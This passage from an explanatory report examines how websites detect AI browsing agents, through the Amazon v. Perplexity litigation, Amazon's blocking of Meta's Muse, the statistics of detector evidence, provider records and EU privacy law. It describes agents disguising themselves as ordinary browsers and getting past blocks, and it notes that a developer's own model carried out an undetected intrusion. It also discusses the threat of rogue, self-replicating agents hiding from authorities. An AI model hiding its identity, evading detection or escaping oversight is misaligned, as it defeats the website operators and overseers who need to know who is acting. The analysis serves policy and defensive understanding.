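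The blog Educated Guesswork separates three complaints in Amazon's case: that Comet has security flaws, that it deprives users of Amazon's personalised shopping, and that it presents itself as Chrome. A truthful user-agent string would directly fix only the third, since an agent that identified itself could still follow malicious instructions on a page or choose a slow delivery. Disclosure would matter for the first two mainly because it would let Amazon block the agent.

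### What the courts decided

The district court relied on a 2016 decision against a company called Power Ventures. Facebook users had shared their login details with the company, but Facebook could still withdraw its permission, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. The district court found it mattered that Amazon had not given permission, whether or not its customers had agreed, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

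On appeal, much depended on which computer contacts Amazon. In a brief supporting Perplexity, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), Mozilla and three other organisations described Comet as three components: a browser and an assistant that run on the user's computer, and Perplexity's servers, which receive the user's instructions and some information about the page, then determine the next action. They said that only the browser communicates with Amazon and that the user's password stays on the user's device. They argued that a law against break-ins shouldn't let a company decide which tools people use to visit its website. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) describes a second brief, which warned that Amazon's reading of the law would discourage journalists and researchers who collect information with automated tools.

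The Ninth Circuit largely accepted this account. It reasoned that the assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The user, not Perplexity, therefore accesses Amazon's computers. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary users criminally liable for using an agent. *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (Wilson Sonsini, 2026) calls the decision the first federal appeals ruling on how this law applies to agents.

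The court limited its ruling to the meaning of "access" in this case and left other claims open. It did not decide whether an agent must announce itself. In a footnote, it added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after the September defeat (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), Amazon's amended complaint relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

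Amazon also began to block Meta's agent Muse on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Users saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had accepted. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says the agent can use the details without seeing them. About three weeks after the block began, Muse started to sign a small share of its requests.

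Muse could test the limits of the Comet ruling because it runs its browser in the cloud rather than on the user's computer. In comments published with McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman expects courts to look more closely at what a provider does for its users. He compares the case with one from 2007, in which Ticketmaster defeated a company that supplied ticket-buying software and, as he understands the facts, relayed its customers' purchase requests through its own network addresses. If courts do examine the provider's role, an IP address may become important evidence because it can help show whose computer made the request, though it can't prove that an AI is acting.

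Relying on contracts also changes what Amazon has to detect. A customer who logs in has already given Amazon a name and accepted its conditions, so Amazon only needs to show that an agent was active in that account. Even this may be difficult without Perplexity's help. In its original lawsuit, Amazon asked the court to make Perplexity identify every Amazon account that Comet had accessed, which suggests that Amazon's own detection had not found them all.

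### What a detector's score is worth as evidence

A website can block a visitor without proving anything to anyone. In an American civil case, the plaintiff generally has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. A classifier's score doesn't translate directly into either standard. What a flag adds is its likelihood ratio, the recall r divided by the false positive rate f:

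odds after the flag = odds before the flag × r / f

The detector in the earlier base-rate example, which catches 99% of agents and wrongly flags 0.5% of people, has a likelihood ratio of 198. If one session in 1,000 comes from an agent, a flag raises the probability to only 17%. A second piece of evidence that is 50 times as likely for an agent as for a person would raise it to 91%, but only if the two pieces are independent. Fast typing and short key holds from the same session are not independent, because one harness setting or one unusual keyboard can cause both.

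American federal courts also examine the method behind expert evidence, including whether anyone has tested it and what its error rate is. A company that keeps its detector secret to stop bots from evading it may struggle to provide this information. A defendant could also ask for the error rate among people who use the same assistive technology or remote-desktop software as the defendant. The main experiments' results do not include that rate.

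Amazon had stronger evidence than a detection score. Anyone could install Comet, so Amazon could compare traffic from a known copy with the traffic in its store. In August 2025, Amazon introduced a block aimed at Comet. Access stopped, then returned after Perplexity updated the browser, so the block worked somewhat like an experiment. According to the complaint, Perplexity's chief executive didn't deny that Comet was using the store without identifying itself. The two sides could therefore argue about the law rather than about whose agent it was.

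A defender who faces an unknown agent has to establish separately whether a model chose the actions, which program it ran in, which account paid for it and who controlled that account. The decoys in *Say Shibboleth* addressed the first two questions and identified the model in about 90% of runs. Even if the defender knew the model for certain, all of its customers would remain suspects, and anyone can download an open-weight model without an account. Identifying the model is still useful because an investigator then knows which company to ask for records.

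### Counting agents

Governments and researchers who want to know how many agents are in use don't have to classify each visit correctly. They can correct the total if they know the detector's error rates. If the detector flags a share s of all sessions, the estimated share that comes from agents is

p = (s − f) / (r − f)

Suppose a detector with 90% recall flags 1.2% of sessions. If it wrongly flags 1% of human sessions, agents account for about 0.2% of all sessions. If it wrongly flags only 0.5%, they account for about 0.8%, which is more than three times as many. When agents are rare, an accurate count therefore depends more on measuring the false positive rate with a large test on people than on building a better classifier. The detector also has to be retested over time, because its recall can fall unnoticed.

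Some commercial uses are counts of this kind. Amazon's advertisers pay for views by people, and Amazon says in its complaint that it has to filter out views by agents before it sends the bill. Misclassifying one view costs almost nothing, but errors that always run in the same direction would overcharge or undercharge every advertiser.

The unit counted matters as much as the error rate. Wang and colleagues say in their introduction that 38.7% of the million most popular websites received AI bot traffic in 2024, but later attribute 38.7% of all web traffic to AI bots, citing the same Cloudflare source. Only the first claim can be right, because they also report that AI bots made up 8.7% of web page traffic in 2025. Depending on the unit, an agent that makes 10,000 requests, a person who runs five agents and a company that runs 50,000 copies of one agent could each count as one or as many.

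Counts from inside a system are usually better defined. Canale and Soulis cite a study of 128,018 projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code, which estimated that between 22.2% and 28.7% already used coding agents. They also cite an analysis of 177,436 tools made for agents, in which tools that change something, rather than only look it up, grew from 27% to 65% of usage in 16 months. Neither study measures how many agents exist, but a regulator interested in risk may learn more from what agents can do than from their number. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* describes the disclosure practices of 30 products but doesn't count how many copies of them people run.

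Organisations also undercount their own agents. Canale and Soulis quote a vendor as saying that security teams see about a third of the AI in use at their companies. The vendor sells discovery tools, so it has reason to stress the unseen two thirds. Nobody can check the total independently, because doing so would require finding the same hidden software.

### Agents that nobody controls or admits to running

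An agent may keep working after its owner has lost track of it, or after it has left the environment where it was supposed to stay. It can still use the same browser, harness and model as an ordinary agent. Unlike an ordinary agent, it has nobody directing it or willing to answer for it, but its clicks and network packets don't reveal this. An outside detector can find candidates, but somebody then has to trace each one to an owner and ask whether the owner is directing it and will answer for it.

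Whether detection without cooperation is practical depends on the number of candidates and the detector's false positive rate. If 10 of 10 million cloud accounts hosted an uncooperative AI agent, a detector with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.01% would produce about 1,000 false leads and 9 real ones. A national agency could investigate that many. With a false positive rate of 1%, it would have about 100,000 false leads. No published test of agent detection has included enough people or ordinary programs to establish a rate as low as 0.01%.

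*Visibility into AI Agents*, a 2024 paper by Chan, Ezell and colleagues, proposed three other sources of information: identifiers attached to agents, monitoring while they run and logs of what they did. All three depend on cooperation from somebody, though not always from the agent's developer. For agents that people run on their own, the paper looks to the companies that supply computing power and online services. Those companies hold records that a website lacks:

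| Who holds the records | What they can show | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The customer account, prompts, replies and tool calls | Agents that use another provider or run a model themselves |
| Cloud host | Who rents a machine, when it runs and where it connects | What the software is doing, agents on home computers |
| Payment firm | Who paid whom, when and how much | Whether a person or an agent ordered the payment |
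| Website or attacked server | What the agent did there, and from which address | The account and the person behind it |

The records are most useful when combined. A server's log gives an address and a time, the cloud host can match these to a customer, and the payment firm can identify who paid. A model provider can check whether any customer's agent sent the same commands at the same times. The evidence that settled the Hugging Face case came from OpenAI's logs, not the victim's. But records help only if someone reads them, and Anthropic overlooked one intrusion by its own model for about seven months.

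The chain can also break if a reseller stands between the provider and the customer, or if the model runs on the user's own computer, where no provider has records of it. If an agent pays with a stolen card, the payment records lead only to the victim. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), by Clymer, Wijk and Barnes of the evaluator METR, argues that uncontrolled agents could spread across many small, hidden groups of computers, which authorities would find hard to shut down. The only evidence of those agents may be the traces they leave on websites and servers. Those traces may not share one recognisable pattern if operators build custom infrastructure, as the expert in *Signals in the Noise* expects.

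### Do identity schemes make detection unnecessary?

Some people expect signatures and identifiers to replace detection. They argue that a site doesn't have to recognise a dishonest agent if it admits only honest ones, by checking for a valid signature and refusing everybody else. Standards bodies are working on the technical side. In February 2026, for example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology proposed a project on identity and authorisation for software agents in organisations.

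Refusing every visitor without a key or signature works where the owner can enrol all legitimate visitors in advance. A company can require a key from each program that connects to its internal databases and refuse anything without one, whether it is an agent, a script or a person. Most human visitors to a public website have no signature, so a site that refused unsigned visitors would have to let people prove that they are human in another way, for example with an identity document or an approved device. Otherwise, it still has to detect which unsigned visitors are people.

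Others, including Wang and colleagues, argue that identity schemes need detection to catch agents that don't enrol, since a malicious operator can stay silent and even a well-meaning one may sign inconsistently. They add that systems that charge AI bots for each page must recognise a bot before billing it. Cloudflare's dispute with Perplexity offers some support for this view. Corral and colleagues say that Cloudflare's bot detection flagged all the disguised crawling they observed, and that the crawler couldn't pass its challenges. Cloudflare sells that detection and can only report the disguised traffic it noticed. Still, the challenges could stop the traffic even though the companies disagreed about whose it was.

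Detection can support an identity scheme without being nearly perfect, as long as it makes hiding a worse choice than signing. In the test by Chen and colleagues, a visitor using ChatGPT's name received the normal page on 74% of popular sites. If a hidden agent received the normal page whenever it escaped detection, a developer who cared only about access would do better by hiding until sites caught more than 26% of hidden agents. Proof of identity would lower that threshold if sites refused fewer verified agents, and fines or lawsuits would lower it further. Cloudflare's free tools fully blocked only one of the seven agents in the FP-Agent test, which is well below 26%.

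The argument for detection is weaker against serious attackers. An intruder doesn't need the better treatment that declared agents get, so no realistic detection rate would persuade it to enrol in an identity scheme. Perplexity's update in August 2025 shows how quickly even a commercial developer can respond to a block. A site facing somebody who keeps changing their agent needs to keep detecting it and to limit the damage when detection fails. An identity scheme helps only by removing honest agents from the traffic the site has to examine.

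### What privacy law allows

Detection also has legal limits because the scripts observe every visitor. In the EU, Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive requires consent before a website stores or reads information on a visitor's device. The main exception is for access strictly necessary to provide a service the visitor has asked for. European regulators have applied this rule to device fingerprinting since 2014, whether or not the fingerprint includes a name.

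A security purpose doesn't automatically satisfy the exception. In March 2023, the French data protection authority, CNIL, fined the scooter company Cityscoot €125,000. Most of the case concerned the company's tracking of scooters, but one violation was using Google's reCAPTCHA, which reads information from the visitor's device, without asking for consent. A detector that uses the data only to protect the service may have a stronger claim to the exception than one whose supplier also uses the data for other purposes. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a clearer exception for security. Without one, when a website asks for consent, an agent can click "refuse" to avoid detection.

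Data protection law also applies if the measurements relate to an identifiable person. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a website can often rely on its legitimate interest in preventing fraud, but it must collect no more data than it needs and can't keep it indefinitely. Typing rhythm can count as biometric data, which has stricter protection when somebody uses it to identify a particular person. A detector that only distinguishes people from agents may fall outside that stricter rule. If the company later used the same recordings to recognise returning visitors, the rule would probably apply. California's privacy law similarly counts keystroke patterns as biometric information when they can establish who somebody is.

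The GDPR also restricts decisions that a machine makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects. This might cover closing a seller's account or rejecting an application for benefits because a classifier mislabels the person as an agent, and the person could then demand that a human review the decision. It probably doesn't cover refusing to show somebody a news article.

Network observers face a separate rule, the ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of communications and their traffic data. An internet provider in the EU therefore can't freely analyse its customers' packet timing to learn which agents they use. An employer has more freedom on its own network, but it must still inform its staff and keep the monitoring proportionate.
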